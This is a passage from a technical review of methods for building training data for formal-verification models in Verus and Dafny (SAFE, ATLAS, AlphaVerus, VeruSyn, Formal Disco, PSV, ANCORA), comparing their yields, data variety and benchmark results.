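The model hardly improved on MBPP, the largest part, after round 1. The gain in round 2 came entirely from the contest programs, which are mostly loops over arrays, and from the tutorial examples. By round 3 the model could solve 35 of the 38 contest programs within ten attempts, leaving little room for improvement on that part. Chen and colleagues' claim that the round 1 model beat GPT-4o on everything except the tutorials is true only for first attempts, since GPT-4o solved two more MBPP tasks than that model within ten attempts.

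Round 3 solved one more task than round 2 on the first attempt and six more within ten attempts. Chen and colleagues tested such differences with p-values, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. Between rounds 2 and 3, the p-value was 1.00 for first attempts and 0.55 for ten attempts, so the data show no clear improvement. Between rounds 1 and 3, the values were 0.06 and 0.04, which is modest evidence that the loop as a whole helps. The paper also reports much smaller p-values for the separate parts, but some cannot be right. For example, it reports 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for a gain of seven tasks out of 23, but the paired t-test the team used would give at least about 0.005.

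### Why the third round added little

Round 1 more than doubled the number of verified programs, from 3,673 to 8,368, but round 2 raised it by only 16%. The programs still unproved after round 2 had a wrong specification, a faulty function, or a proof too hard for the model. Repeating the loop helps only with the hard proofs.

It does not always help even then. Chen and colleagues describe a function that copies the even numbers from one list to another. Its proof needs `reveal`, a Verus command that lets the solver use the definition of a function. The final model wrote roughly the right loop invariant but never finished the proof, even after a very large number of attempts. Chen and colleagues suspect that `reveal` never occurs in the training data. Expert iteration can make a model better at annotations it already writes occasionally, but it cannot teach an annotation that is missing from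 the seed set and that the model never writes. They suggest using a larger and more varied seed set.

A smaller model's gains levelled off less clearly. When the team repeated the process with a 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeekCoder, pass@1 rose from 1.4% before training to 13.0%, 19.4% and 21.6% over the three rounds. Pass@10 still rose from 26.7% to 40.3% in round 3. Three rounds may therefore be a reasonable place to stop for the large model, but not necessarily for others.

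In the paper's introduction, the final 33B model scores 79.14% on VerusBench when it may also repair its failed proofs, but the results table gives 70.50%. The two numbers seem to come from different limits on how many proofs the model could generate. The limit for the table was 110 per task. An appendix reports a 20.86% failure rate, which matches the 79.14% success rate, after 100 first attempts and 100 repairs of each. That is up to 10,100 proofs per task, so 70.50% is the fairer number to compare with other systems.

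### What training adds to a prompt

GPT-4o solved 11.5% of VerusBench at the first attempt with a short prompt and four examples, and 25.9% with the long prompt. With 100 attempts, it solved 43.9% and 46.8%, so the long prompt mostly reduced the number of attempts needed and made few additional tasks solvable. The trained DeepSeekCoder solved 43.2% at the first attempt and 59.7% within 100, using a prompt of a few sentences and no examples. Before training, it had solved 9.4% and 32.4%.

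One of the paper's examples shows the kind of habit that the model acquired. The function adds 4 to every element of an array of 32-bit integers, the largest of which is 2,147,483,647. In simplified notation:

```
add_four(x)
    requires    every element of x ≤ 2,147,483,643
    ensures     x has the same length as before
                every element is 4 more than before

    i := 0
    while i < length(x)
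        invariant   i ≤ length(x)
                    x has the same length as before
                    elements before position i are 4 more than before
                    elements from position i on are unchanged
                    every original element ≤ 2,147,483,643    <- only in SAFE's proof
        x[i] := x[i] + 4
        i := i + 1
```

Without the long prompt, GPT-4o wrote the first four invariants but left out the last. Verus could not rule out an overflow in the addition without that bound. The long prompt includes an instruction to copy such bounds. The fine-tuned model copied the bound without that instruction, presumably because many of its training proofs contain copied bounds.

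The gap was far larger on CodeNet-Test, a set of 1,435 tasks that Chen and colleagues held back from CodeNet. GPT-4o solved 0.3% at the first attempt, or 2.9% with the long prompt, and the trained model solved 43.8%. They conclude that long prompts generalise poorly. But SAFE's own specification model generated the specifications for this test, and the trained model had been trained on thousands of similar tasks, mostly from the same collection of programs. VerusBench is the better comparison because people wrote its specifications.

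### The same idea in Dafny

*ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2025) also starts from ordinary programs with test cases, but produces Dafny. Its source is about 12,800 programming-contest problems with Python solutions. A model first writes a Dafny function signature, a specification and tests. The system then freezes these, and a model writes new Dafny code and a proof to satisfy them. This produced 2,751 verified programs, or about 21 for every 100 problems, a yield similar to SAFE's. The system succeeded more than twice as often on easy problems as on hard ones. The exact rates are uncertain, because the successes in the paper's table by difficulty add up to 4,417, not 2,751.

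SAFE starts with the code and then looks for a specification and proof that fit it, whereas ATLAS starts with the specification and lets the model choose code that is easy to verify. ATLAS's approach avoids unsupported language features, because the Python solution is only a reference. It also produces examples of verified code generation as well as proof completion. However, the resulting code may not resemble what programmers write, which matters if the trained model will have to verify existing software.

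Bakšys and colleagues cut each run of the system into several training tasks, such as writing a specification from English or repairing a failed program, and obtained 19,385 examples. They did not use the trained model to generate more data. Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, a small open-weights model, on these examples raised its score on DafnyBench from 32.4% to 56.9%. Since Dafny can verify 26.9% of that benchmark with no annotations, the model had contributed very little before fine-tuning. Bakšys and colleagues expect that moving the system to Verus would take "modest effort". That seems plausible for the specifications and tests, but Verus's overflow checks and Rust's ownership rules would make the code and proofs harder to write than in Dafny.

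### Cost and yield against translation

Aggarwal and colleagues criticise SAFE as expensive to start because it needed more than a month of GPT-4o output, while AlphaVerus used one open-weights model and "100 times less data". They are right about the GPT-4o output. The data claim is roughly right for source programs (562 for AlphaVerus against 45,395 for SAFE), but AlphaVerus's 247 accepted translations are about a fortieth of SAFE's 9,706 verified programs.

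They also compared the systems on proof completion for MBPP. AlphaVerus solved 75.7% of the tasks, SAFE solved 59.0%, and *AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which uses hand-written prompts for particular kinds of proof error, solved 65.4%. However, SAFE's result comes from a 33-billion-parameter model that could write at most 110 proofs per task. AlphaVerus used a 70-billion-parameter model, and in its usual setting it writes 256 candidates before the tree search begins. The comparison shows that a few hundred examples can be enough for a large model that is allowed many attempts, but it is weak evidence about which dataset is better.

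Di and colleagues tested the data more directly by fine-tuning the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on each dataset. They gave each fine-tuned model 100 attempts per task, without repair.

| Training data | VerusBench | MBPP | HumanEval | VeruSAGE-Bench (systems code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| AlphaVerus | 22% | 33% | 14% | 11% |
| SAFE | 65% | 62% | 19% | 6% |

For small programs, SAFE's data are much better for fine-tuning than AlphaVerus's. At the first attempt on VerusBench, fine-tuning on SAFE's data gives 22%, against 0% with AlphaVerus's. But AlphaVerus's 247 programs were meant as prompt examples and are very few for fine-tuning. On MBPP, they gave 75.7% as prompt examples for the 70-billion-parameter model and 33% as training data for Qwen. Models and budgets differ between these two results, but a small collection is probably more useful in a prompt.

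Training on SAFE's data made Qwen worse at systems code. The SAFE and AlphaVerus datasets both consist of programs of about 40 lines. Di and colleagues looked for 20 Verus features and found that only four appear in more than 0.5% of SAFE's programs, and five in more than 0.5% of AlphaVerus's. They found loop invariants in 46% of SAFE's programs and 79% of AlphaVerus's. AlphaVerus had removed source programs that needed no annotations, whereas many of SAFE's 9,706 programs probably have short proofs that are of little use for training. The two datasets therefore differ less in useful proof material than in number of programs.

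SAFE used GPT-4o for a month and got enough data to fine-tune a model that works with a short prompt and runs without any commercial service. AlphaVerus avoided this expensive first step but has to include examples in every prompt.

A cold start would be easier today. In tests by Di and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 46% of VerusBench (by then 150 tasks) at the first attempt with a plain prompt, well above GPT-4o with a long prompt. The choice of model still matters, since o4-mini solved none at the first attempt. *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) describes a Verus repair model whose initial training used 461 repair examples, made from 249 programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the reasoning in these examples. It was given a failed proof and a correct one, and had to explain how to get from the first to the second. This is much easier than finding a proof, but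 it requires already having a correct one.

### Choosing a route for a new language

Translation suits a verification language when a similar language already has at least a few hundred verified programs. It doesn't need test cases or a model that can already write proofs in the new language, because the source program provides the specification and the main idea of the proof. It also takes fewer resources, which helps a team that cannot fine-tune a large model.

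SAFE's method suits a verifier for a popular language, such as Rust, with many small programs that have test cases. It requires a model that can prove at least some of these programs correct, and enough computing power to fine-tune another model. Without test cases, a team would need another way to reject bad specifications. If the verification language has its own syntax and few ordinary programs, ATLAS's version suits it better because it can start from Python.

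A team could also use translation for the seed set and ordinary programs for the later rounds. Results from Di and colleagues suggest this could work for Verus. After fine-tuning on AlphaVerus's collection alone, Qwen solved none of the VerusBench problems on the first attempt but 22% of them within 100. Occasional successes like these are enough to start expert iteration.

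## Generating new verified programs without a source collection

AlphaVerus could translate at most 562 Dafny programs, and SAFE could prove at most 21,398 Rust functions. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* introduces VeruSyn, which removes this limit by having a model generate the programs along with their specifications and proofs. VeruSyn produced 6.9 million verified programs, about 700 times as many as SAFE. The main difficulty is keeping the programs different from one another.

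### Leaving the program out of the prompt

Di and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weights model from Meta, to complete proofs, using SAFE's data, including about 15,000 repair examples. They then used the same model for self-synthesis by giving it only the beginning of its usual prompt.

| Use of the model | What the model receives | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
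| Proof completion | Instructions, then a program with its specification | The same program with proof annotations |
| Self-synthesis | Instructions only | A new program with its specification, then the same program with proof annotations |

The instructions end by announcing a Verus program of more than 20 lines with complex logic. When no program follows, the model continues the text and writes one. This works because a language model generates text by predicting the next token, and it can do that for the question as well as for the answer. If I stands for the instructions, S for a program with its specification, and y for the version with a proof, then

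P(S, y | I) = P(S | I) × P(y | S, I).

Proof completion uses only the second factor, because the user supplies S. In self-synthesis, the model first samples S from the first factor. Self-synthesis comes from Magpie, a method that gets chat models to invent general questions. According to Di and colleagues, invented programs need stricter filtering than general questions because they are more likely to contain syntax errors and to resemble each other.

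Verus checks every new program. If a program fails, the model gets one chance to repair it using the error messages. A separate checker removes cheating proofs. The invented programs have no test cases, so VeruSyn cannot check their specifications the way SAFE does.

### Detecting repetition

A model repeats itself more and more as self-synthesis continues, so Di and colleagues check the output in groups of 500 programs and stop when 95% of the latest group duplicate earlier programs. A run of several million programs contains thousands of groups, so one unusually repetitive group could end the run slightly early.

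VeruSyn uses SimHash to find near-duplicate programs. SimHash gives each program a short string of bits, called a fingerprint, so that similar programs get similar fingerprints. Searching for identical text would miss copies that differ only in a comment or a variable name, and checking every pair among 29 million programs would take about 420 trillion comparisons.

There are several versions of SimHash. The best-known one cuts a text into small pieces and uses an ordinary hash function to turn each piece into a string of bits. At each position, the fingerprint gets the bit that most of the pieces have there. Here is an invented example with three pieces per program and four bits per piece:

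| Program | Bits for the three pieces | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1011, 1001, 0011 | 1011 |
| Copy with one piece changed | 1011, 1001, 0110 | 1011 |
| Unrelated program | 0100, 0110, 1100 | 0100 |

The changed copy has the same fingerprint as the original, while the unrelated program's fingerprint differs in all four positions. Real fingerprints are longer, often 64 bits, and two programs count as duplicates if their fingerprints differ in only a few positions.

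The number of distinct programs is an estimate because SimHash compares programs by their text rather than their meaning. If the model copies a program and renames every variable, the copy may look new. Two programs that differ only in a comparison sign may look like duplicates, even though they need different proofs.

### Variants of tutorial examples

Self-synthesis also produces programs that use few of Verus's features. The model learned Verus from SAFE's short functions, many of which are built around loops, and it tends to write similar ones. Poesia and colleagues note that SAFE's data contain no lemmas, although proofs of complex specifications often need them. If the model almost never uses a feature, sampling more programs helps little, as with SAFE and `reveal`.

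The second stream, tutorial-based synthesis, adds the missing features through handwritten seed programs. Verus experts wrote close to 1,000 of them, each demonstrating one point from the Verus tutorial, which covers topics such as quantifiers, bitwise operations, and functions passed as arguments. The model then received a seed program and the relevant part of the tutorial, and had to write a different program that used the same knowledge, had at least 20 lines, and avoided trivial logic. In another version of the prompt, the model saw a faulty program and its correction, and had to write a new program that applied the lesson.

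In the first round, the model wrote 2,000 variants of each seed, or about 2 million programs. Di and colleagues measured how often each feature occurred in the verified programs, and the experts wrote more seeds for the neglected features. In the second round, the model wrote 4,000 variants of each seed, or 5.8 million programs, which implies about 1,450 seeds.

These variants soon become repetitive too. The first round produced about 1,600 distinct programs per seed, and the second produced about 1,800, even though the model wrote twice as many variants. The comparison is not exact, because the second round used a newly trained model and some different seeds, but it suggests that experts would have to keep writing seeds for this source of programs to keep growing.

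VeruSyn combines the streams in two rounds. After the first round, Di and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama model on the verified output of both streams, then used the fine-tuned model to run both streams again. Because this model had been trained on the tutorial features, it could also use them in programs it generated freely.

They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on each stream separately. For self-synthesis, they used only the 900,000 programs from the first round, which the tutorial had not yet influenced. The model trained on these scored 37% on VerusBench at the first attempt, compared with 13% for the one trained on the 1.1 million tutorial programs. On systems code, the tutorial-trained model did slightly better, with 13% against 11% within 100 attempts. Training on the full dataset raised the scores to 57% on VerusBench and 15% on systems code. This improvement probably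 comes more from the mixture of programs than from the dataset's larger size, because VerusBench scores had mostly levelled off by the time training used 5–10% of the data.

### From 43.2 million programs to 6.9 million

The following table shows what happened to the programs from each stream, with counts in millions. The last two rows are calculated from the rounded counts above them.

| | Round 1, self-synthesis | Round 1, tutorial | Round 2, self-synthesis | Round 2, tutorial | Total |
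|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 6.4 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 5.8 | 43.2 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 4.2 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 14.7 |
| Verified | 1.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| Left after the update to a newer Verus | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 6.9 |
| Distinct, as a share of generated | 66% | 80% | 22% | 45% | 34% |
| Verified, as a share of distinct | 24% | 19% | 84% | 42% | 52% |

Verus accepted about 24% of the distinct self-generated programs in the first round and about 84% in the second. Di and colleagues take this as evidence that the second model was better. They also point out that it wrote more than four times as many programs before reaching the stopping rule.

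The improvement looks much smaller when duplicates are included. Verified, distinct programs made up 16% of everything self-synthesis generated in the first round and 18% in the second. The second model made far fewer mistakes but repeated itself far more. It wrote 4.5 times as many programs as the first, but only 1.5 times as many distinct ones.

A higher acceptance rate can also mean that the programs have become easier. Poesia and colleagues warn that a generator judged only by whether its programs verify can raise its success rate by writing only simple ones. The rise from 24% to 84% probably reflects both better proofs and more familiar programs, but the published counts are not enough to separate the two effects.

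Repair also improved, with a single attempt fixing about 3% of the failed self-generated programs in the first round and about 44% in the second. By then, the second model had trained on the first round's repairs as well as on programs that had passed without repair.

Tutorial programs were harder to verify, with acceptance rates of 19% and 42%, and they make up only 1.1 million of the final 6.9 million programs. A different generator might have produced fewer rejected programs. When Di and colleagues later fine-tuned Llama and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the synthesized programs, Qwen solved 79% of VerusBench within 100 attempts and Llama solved 41%. They attribute the difference to Qwen's earlier training on code.

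### Which Verus features the programs use

Di and colleagues took their list of 20 features from the tutorial, searched each dataset for the corresponding keywords and inspected the results by hand. The features fall into these groups:

| Purpose | Features |
|---|---|
| Reasoning about loops and termination | `invariant`, `invariant_except_break`, `decreases` |
| Making statements about many values | `forall`, `exists`, `choose` |
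| Controlling which definitions and facts are available to the solver | `closed spec`, `opaque`, `reveal`, `reveal_with_fuel`, `broadcast` |
| Using special methods of proof | `nonlinear_arith`, `bit_vector`, `compute`, `calc!`, `all_spec`, extensionality |
| Reasoning about functions passed as values | `call_requires`, `call_ensures` |
| Catching mistakes in specifications | `recommends` |

To keep a large proof from timing out, `opaque` hides a function's definition from the solver until `reveal` restores it. Extensionality proves two collections or structures equal by comparing their parts.

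A feature counts as covered if it appears in more than 0.5% of the programs. This threshold means very different things for datasets of different sizes:

| Dataset | Programs | Features covered, out of 20 | Programs a feature must appear in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | about 10,000 | 4 | about 50 |
| AlphaVerus | 247 | 5 | 2 |
| VeruSyn, both streams | 6.9 million | 12 | about 34,500 |
| VeruSAGE-Bench (systems code) | 849 | 16 | 5 |

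VeruSyn covers three times as many features as SAFE, but fewer than systems code does. Its coverage is better in absolute numbers than the table suggests, because all 20 features occur in the synthesized programs and the rarest appears in 8,611 of them, almost as many programs as SAFE has in total. VeruSyn's separate collection of agent logs covers 15 features.

Keyword counts do not show whether a program uses a feature the way real projects do. A short exercise can contain `reveal` without resembling an operating-system kernel. A model trained on all the synthesized programs solved only 15% of the systems tasks within 100 attempts, so training on programs that contain these features is not enough to solve most systems tasks.

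### Taking ideas from outside the model

In both of VeruSyn's streams, the model decides what most of the programs are about. Formal Disco, a system by Poesia and colleagues, instead takes its ideas from GitHub projects. It generates programs in Dafny, Verus and Frama-C, a verification tool for C. For each new program, it picks a random README file, the text that introduces a software project, from a collection of 100,000 repositories. It gives the model this file with up to two snippets from the language's documentation and asks for a small verified program on a related theme. The program does not have to implement what the README describes, which would usually be too ambitious.

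If a program fails verification, a model tries to repair it up to three times. If it passes, a model extends it, for instance with a new function or lemma, and the verifier checks it again. Dividing the work this way produced Dafny programs averaging 268 lines. A single agent that wrote each program in one go averaged 85 lines and never exceeded 128.

Poesia and colleagues measure variety by entropy. They choose a property f of a program, such as the structure of its loops, and calculate the share P(v) of programs in the dataset D that have each value v of that property. The entropy is

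H(f, D) = −Σᵥ P(v) log₂ P(v).

If every program has the same loop structure, the entropy is 0, so a million copies of one program have no more entropy than one copy. If eight structures are equally common, the entropy is 3 bits.

They then removed each outside source in turn, using Dafny and Claude models. Without the READMEs, the entropy of the words in function and variable names fell from 8.1 to 5.9 bits in samples of equal size, and the number of distinct words fell from 555 to 151. The model mostly wrote textbook data structures, and its most common words included "stack", "reverse" and "insert". Only 12.8% of attempts gave a verified program, compared with 23.0% with the READMEs. Without the documentation snippets, four of the 30 Dafny features they tracked never appeared. These results are good evidence for VeruSyn's use of a tutorial, and they suggest that self-synthesis would also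 benefit from outside themes.

Formal Disco also favours unusual programs when it chooses training data. The surprisal of a program is −log₂ of the share of programs with the same value of a property, so a loop structure that occurs in one program out of 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The system ranks programs by surprisal on each of four properties, takes each program's best rank, and trains only on the top third of successful examples. The average surprisal over a dataset is its entropy, a measure of variety. Over five rounds on Verus, the variety of the generated programs tended to increase on all four properties, while VeruSyn's self-synthesis became more repetitive in its second round.

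Poesia and colleagues also compared existing Verus datasets by drawing samples of increasing size from each. On three of four properties, VeruSyn's entropy stopped growing long before they had sampled the whole dataset. On the fourth, the form of the annotations, it eventually overtook the entropy of the programs that Claude had generated for Formal Disco. VeruSyn's loops were less varied than those in SAFE, the dataset its generator started from. VeruSyn's 6.9 million programs are about 700 times as many as SAFE's, so the increase in variety is far smaller than the increase in size.

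More varied training data seems to help a model when it can make many attempts. Poesia and colleagues used the same method to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on Formal Disco's Verus programs and, separately, on SAFE's. On VerusBench, the Formal Disco model scored 43.0% on the first attempt and the SAFE model 40.9%. Within 32 attempts, the two models reached 59.1% and about 51%, respectively. Poesia and colleagues did not report the same test for VeruSyn's data, so it is unclear whether a smaller but more varied dataset would beat a very large one.

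### Keeping the data valid as Verus changes

A Verus release in autumn 2025 required `decreases` clauses for loops by default and reorganised some of the libraries that programs import. Many of VeruSyn's existing programs then failed. A model trained on them would have learned to write loops without `decreases` clauses, and Verus would have rejected those loops for that reason alone.

The expression in a `decreases` clause must shrink at every step and never fall below zero. Verus' *Recursive functions, decreases, fuel* explains why recursive functions used in specifications need such a clause. Suppose a developer defines f(i) as f(i) + 1. If Verus accepted this definition, f(3) would equal f(3) + 1, so 0 would equal 1, and the developer could prove anything.

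The reason for checking termination is weaker for executable code, because a loop that never ends does not make the logic contradictory. The Verus guide describes the check as a lint, a warning about likely mistakes. The check also assumes that every function the loop calls will terminate. Developers can turn it off with a single attribute. Adding that attribute to the old programs would have been an easy way to keep them, but the model would then have learned to write code that fails under the default settings. The compulsory clause also blocks cheating proofs that rely on an endless loop.

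Di and colleagues repaired the programs instead. They gave each program that failed under the new release to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with instructions to add the missing clauses, replace the old imports and leave everything else unchanged. One example in the prompt is a loop that keeps subtracting 2 from a number. In simplified notation, the repaired version looks like this:

```
while s ≥ 2
    invariant   (as before)
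    decreases   s                 <- new
    s := s - 2
```

The value of s falls by 2 on every pass. It cannot become negative, because the loop only runs when s is at least 2. The clause is this simple for many loops, such as the number of elements left to process, so even a model that is weak at Verus can often write it. Di and colleagues then ran the new version of Verus on every repaired program and checked that the model had not altered the specification. They discarded the programs that still failed.

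The update removed about 10% of the verified programs. Based on rounded counts, it removed roughly 8% of the self-generated programs and 20% of the tutorial programs, which were meant to supply the rarer features. Generating more tutorial variants afterwards could restore the balance.

Further breaks are likely because Verus is still under active development. Its developers warn that features may be missing or broken, and they identify packages by date, as in version 0.0.0-2026-03-01-0109 (Verus, 2026), instead of using stable version numbers.

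Microsoft Research has made the data public through its page for *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, so other teams that use it face the same maintenance problem. The problem matters little for some uses. *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (Pu Zhao, Changdi Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the data to teach a model how to respond to error messages, and that model does not have to write Verus proofs. But a team training a model for Verus needs to check the dataset against the Verus release it plans to use, and repair or remove the programs that fail.

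## Letting a model set itself problems at the right difficulty

A model learns little from problems that it always or never solves, but in VeruSyn, Di and colleagues did not control how hard the generated programs were for the model trained on them. *Propose, Solve, Verify*, by Alex Wilf, Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues, describes a system called PSV that aims for problems the model solves only some of the time. PSV measures how often the current model solves each problem and uses this to guide the writing of new ones.

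For verified code generation, PSV pairs a proposer that writes specifications with a solver that writes code and proofs to satisfy them. The solver starts as Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, an open-weights coding model about a tenth the size of the models SAFE and VeruSyn trained.

### One round of the loop

The loop starts from a set of specifications, such as those in the Dafny2Verus collection. It does not use the solutions that come with them as training targets.

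```
problems := starting specifications
solver   := base model
repeat
    for each problem
        solver writes 10 solutions, and Verus checks each one
        pass rate := accepted solutions / 10
    training set := one accepted solution per solved problem
    solver := base model, fine-tuned on the training set
    proposer writes new specifications, guided by the pass rates
    problems := problems + new specifications that pass the filters
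```

The solver retries every problem each round, so the pass rates reflect its current ability. Fine-tuning starts from the base model each round, not from the previous round's solver. Because each solved problem contributes one solution, an easy problem with ten accepted solutions counts no more in training than a hard problem with one.

Wilf and colleagues sort the problems into four classes, with thresholds at pass rates of 0.8 and 0.2. With ten attempts per problem, the classes are:

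| Accepted solutions | Pass rate | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 0.8 or more | easy |
| 2 to 7 | from 0.2 to below 0.8 | medium |
| 1 | above 0 but below 0.2 | hard |
| 0 | 0 | impossible |

Suppose Verus accepts three of the ten solutions to a problem. The problem's pass rate is 0.3, so it is rated medium difficulty. One of the three accepted solutions goes into the training set. If the retrained solver succeeds nine times out of ten in the next round, the problem is then rated easy.

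Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the solver's chance of success. If the true chance is 30%, the problem has an 85% chance of being labelled medium, a 12% chance of hard and a 3% chance of impossible. The labels are much less reliable for harder problems. At a true chance of 10%, the label is hard 39% of the time, impossible 35% and medium 26%. A problem labelled "impossible" may therefore be one that the solver can sometimes solve.

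The proposer's weights never change. It adapts only through its prompt, which contains twelve earlier problems, three from each class, with their labels. The proposer must consider what makes these examples easy or hard, then write a new specification at a given difficulty level. Requests are split equally among the four classes, one of which is "impossible".

PSV removes duplicates and then uses Verus to check that each new specification is well formed. It attaches a placeholder body to the function and tells Verus to trust that body. On average, 47.7% of the unique specifications passed. Without this filter, the solver would have needed 2.1 times as much computation, with all of the extra going to problems that no program could solve.

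Wilf and colleagues say that the check also ensures logical consistency, but it can't if Verus trusts the body. A specification requiring a result to be both above and below zero would then pass. Such a problem doesn't directly harm the training set, because it has no accepted solution, but it wastes ten attempts every round. A weak specification can do more harm, because a trivial solution to it can enter the training set.

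### Why PSV ignores rejected solutions

PSV could have used reinforcement learning that also penalises rejected solutions. A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. In the example with three successes in ten, the average reward is 0.3. An accepted solution's reward is 0.7 above this average and a rejected one's is 0.3 below it, so training makes the three accepted solutions more likely and the seven rejected ones less likely.

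Wilf and colleagues decided against GRPO because Verus is sound but incomplete. Any solution it accepts satisfies the specification, but it may reject a correct program, such as the binary search without its middle invariant. GRPO would then make the model less likely to write that correct loop, whereas training only on accepted solutions leaves the loop out of the training data.

This is a sensible precaution, but not a decisive argument. The solver's task is to write code with a proof that Verus accepts, so correct code without such a proof is still a failure. The PSV experiments did not include GRPO. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) used it to train models on a fixed set of Dafny problems. After Tan removed problems with faulty specifications, the share of verified solutions rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, so incompleteness evidently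 does not stop GRPO from working.

### Running the loop on the benchmark's own problems

Wilf and colleagues use the term test-time training for starting the loop from the specifications of the benchmark later used to test the solver. They compared PSV with two baselines, using the same 3-billion-parameter model for all three. One was ordinary expert iteration, which is the same loop without new problems. The other used AlphaVerus's prompt of 50 examples but not its tree search.

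| Method | Dafny2Verus pass@1 | Dafny2Verus pass@10 | MBPP pass@1 | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus prompt, no training | 24.1% | 63.4% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Expert iteration, no new problems | 34.5% | 63.4% | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| PSV | 65.6% | 80.1% | 36.8% | 19.1% |

On Dafny2Verus, expert iteration succeeded more often on the first attempt than the AlphaVerus prompt did, but solved no more problems within ten attempts. PSV improved both results. These are averages over five runs, and the 31-point gap at pass@1 is far larger than the variation between runs.

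On MBPP and HumanEval, expert iteration did worse than prompting. Both sets are small, and the untrained model could solve few of their problems, so there was little to train on. New problems made the largest relative difference on MBPP, where they raised pass@1 almost tenfold.

These scores are relevant to a team that has a fixed list of specifications and wants programs for them. They are not evidence of general skill, because the solver may have trained on its own earlier solution to a test problem. PSV also improved scores on benchmarks it did not start from, but by less.

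### More questions and more rounds

Wilf and colleagues varied the number of questions the proposer writes per round. On Dafny2Verus, going from 4,000 to 32,000 questions raised pass@1 from 59.5% to 74.3%, or about five points per doubling. On the other two benchmarks, going from 1,000 to 32,000 raised pass@1 from 22.3% to 44.3% (MBPP) and from 13.9% to 26.3% (HumanEval).

They also kept the total number of questions fixed and divided it among more rounds. The results are pass@1 on Dafny2Verus.

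| Total questions | All in one round | Over five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% | 42.3% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 44.3% |
| 4,000 | 28.0% | 46.9% |

A thousand questions over five rounds worked much better than four thousand in one round. This may be partly because later questions can build on a stronger solver and newer labels. But more rounds take more computation, because the solver tries the whole pool again each round. If the solver tries the starting problems once before the first questions arrive, five rounds require three times as many attempts as one.

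Expert iteration reached 34.5% without any new questions, which is better than one round with 4,000 new questions. Repetition therefore helps on its own. This supports running several rounds, but the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from better-chosen questions.

### Removing one part at a time

Three ablations, each removing one part of PSV, show what it depends on. The last column averages pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10 over all three benchmarks, with Dafny2Verus as the starting set.

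| Version | Dafny2Verus pass@1 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full PSV | 65.6% | 43.3% |
| Without difficulty labels | 60.2% | 40.9% |
| With fixed examples in the proposer's prompt | 55.0% | 38.7% |
| Without verification of solutions | 31.8% | 27.9% |

Verification matters most, because the new problems were useful only when Verus could filter out the wrong solutions. When Wilf and colleagues trained the solver on all its solutions, right or wrong, it did slightly worse on Dafny2Verus than a solver trained by expert iteration without new problems.

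Removing the difficulty labels lowered performance on Dafny2Verus by about five points. The difference was statistically significant for six of the nine scores in the average. The proposer's prompt still specified a target difficulty but no longer gave the difficulty of the examples. The result therefore measures the value of the labels rather than the value of requesting problems at different difficulty levels.

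When Wilf and colleagues drew the examples once from the starting set and used them for every request, performance fell by about eleven points and the share of unique proposals fell from 45.3% to 29.3%. Full PSV had 2.26 times as many solvable questions for training as this version. They attribute the lower performance to reduced variety, but fixed examples also prevent the proposer from building on newer, harder problems, and the ablation does not separate these two effects.

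Another experiment varied the difficulty of the examples shown to the proposer and of the problems it had to write. Requesting only hard problems gave 64.5% on Dafny2Verus, almost the same as requesting all four levels, while requesting only easy ones gave 58.7%. Showing only easy examples and requesting hard problems gave the lowest score, 54.3%. Limiting the range of examples lowered the score more than changing the requested difficulty did, which again suggests that variety is at least as important as difficulty.

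### How loosely the requests control difficulty

It makes sense that the labels have only a modest effect, since the proposer follows them poorly. The next table shows how often the solver succeeded on the problems it received. The standard deviation measures how much the pass rates vary around their average.

| Requested level | Mean pass rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.55 | 0.47 |
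| Medium | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Hard | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The average pass rates are in the right order, but all three fall in the medium class, since a problem counts as easy only at 0.8 or above and as hard only below 0.2. The spread is also very large. The "easy" problems have an average pass rate of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.47. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is about 0.50, which would occur if the solver always succeeded on 55% of the problems and always failed on the rest. Most of the "easy" problems must therefore have been either very easy or nearly impossible for the solver.

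PSV makes up for this by proposing many questions. On average, 45.3% of them are unique and 47.7% of the unique ones are valid, so only about 22% reach the solver. If these averages hold for the largest runs, 32,000 questions per round would give roughly 7,000 usable specifications.

### Training the proposer as well

A proposer might judge difficulty better if it learned from its mistakes. Yang (2026) tested this in *ANCORA*, using the same benchmarks and base model. In this method, reinforcement learning trains one model as both proposer and solver. At each step, the model writes eight variations on each of eight existing problems, then tries to solve each valid one eight times. The proposer receives a reward of 1 if exactly one of the eight attempts succeeds, and 0 otherwise.

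If the solver's chance of success on a problem is p, the probability of exactly one success is

8 × p × (1 − p)⁷.

The chance that exactly one of eight attempts succeeds is highest, at 39%, when the solver's success rate p is 1/8. It falls to 20% at p = 0.3 and 3% at p = 0.5. The proposer therefore gets the most reward for writing problems that the solver solves only occasionally. The solver's training also emphasises these problems. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets a weight of +7 and each failure gets −1, whereas if four succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure −1. A new problem joins the pool only if it differs enough from the existing ones and at least one attempt has solved it. The pool grew from 436 problems to 1,258 in the first 1,500 steps.

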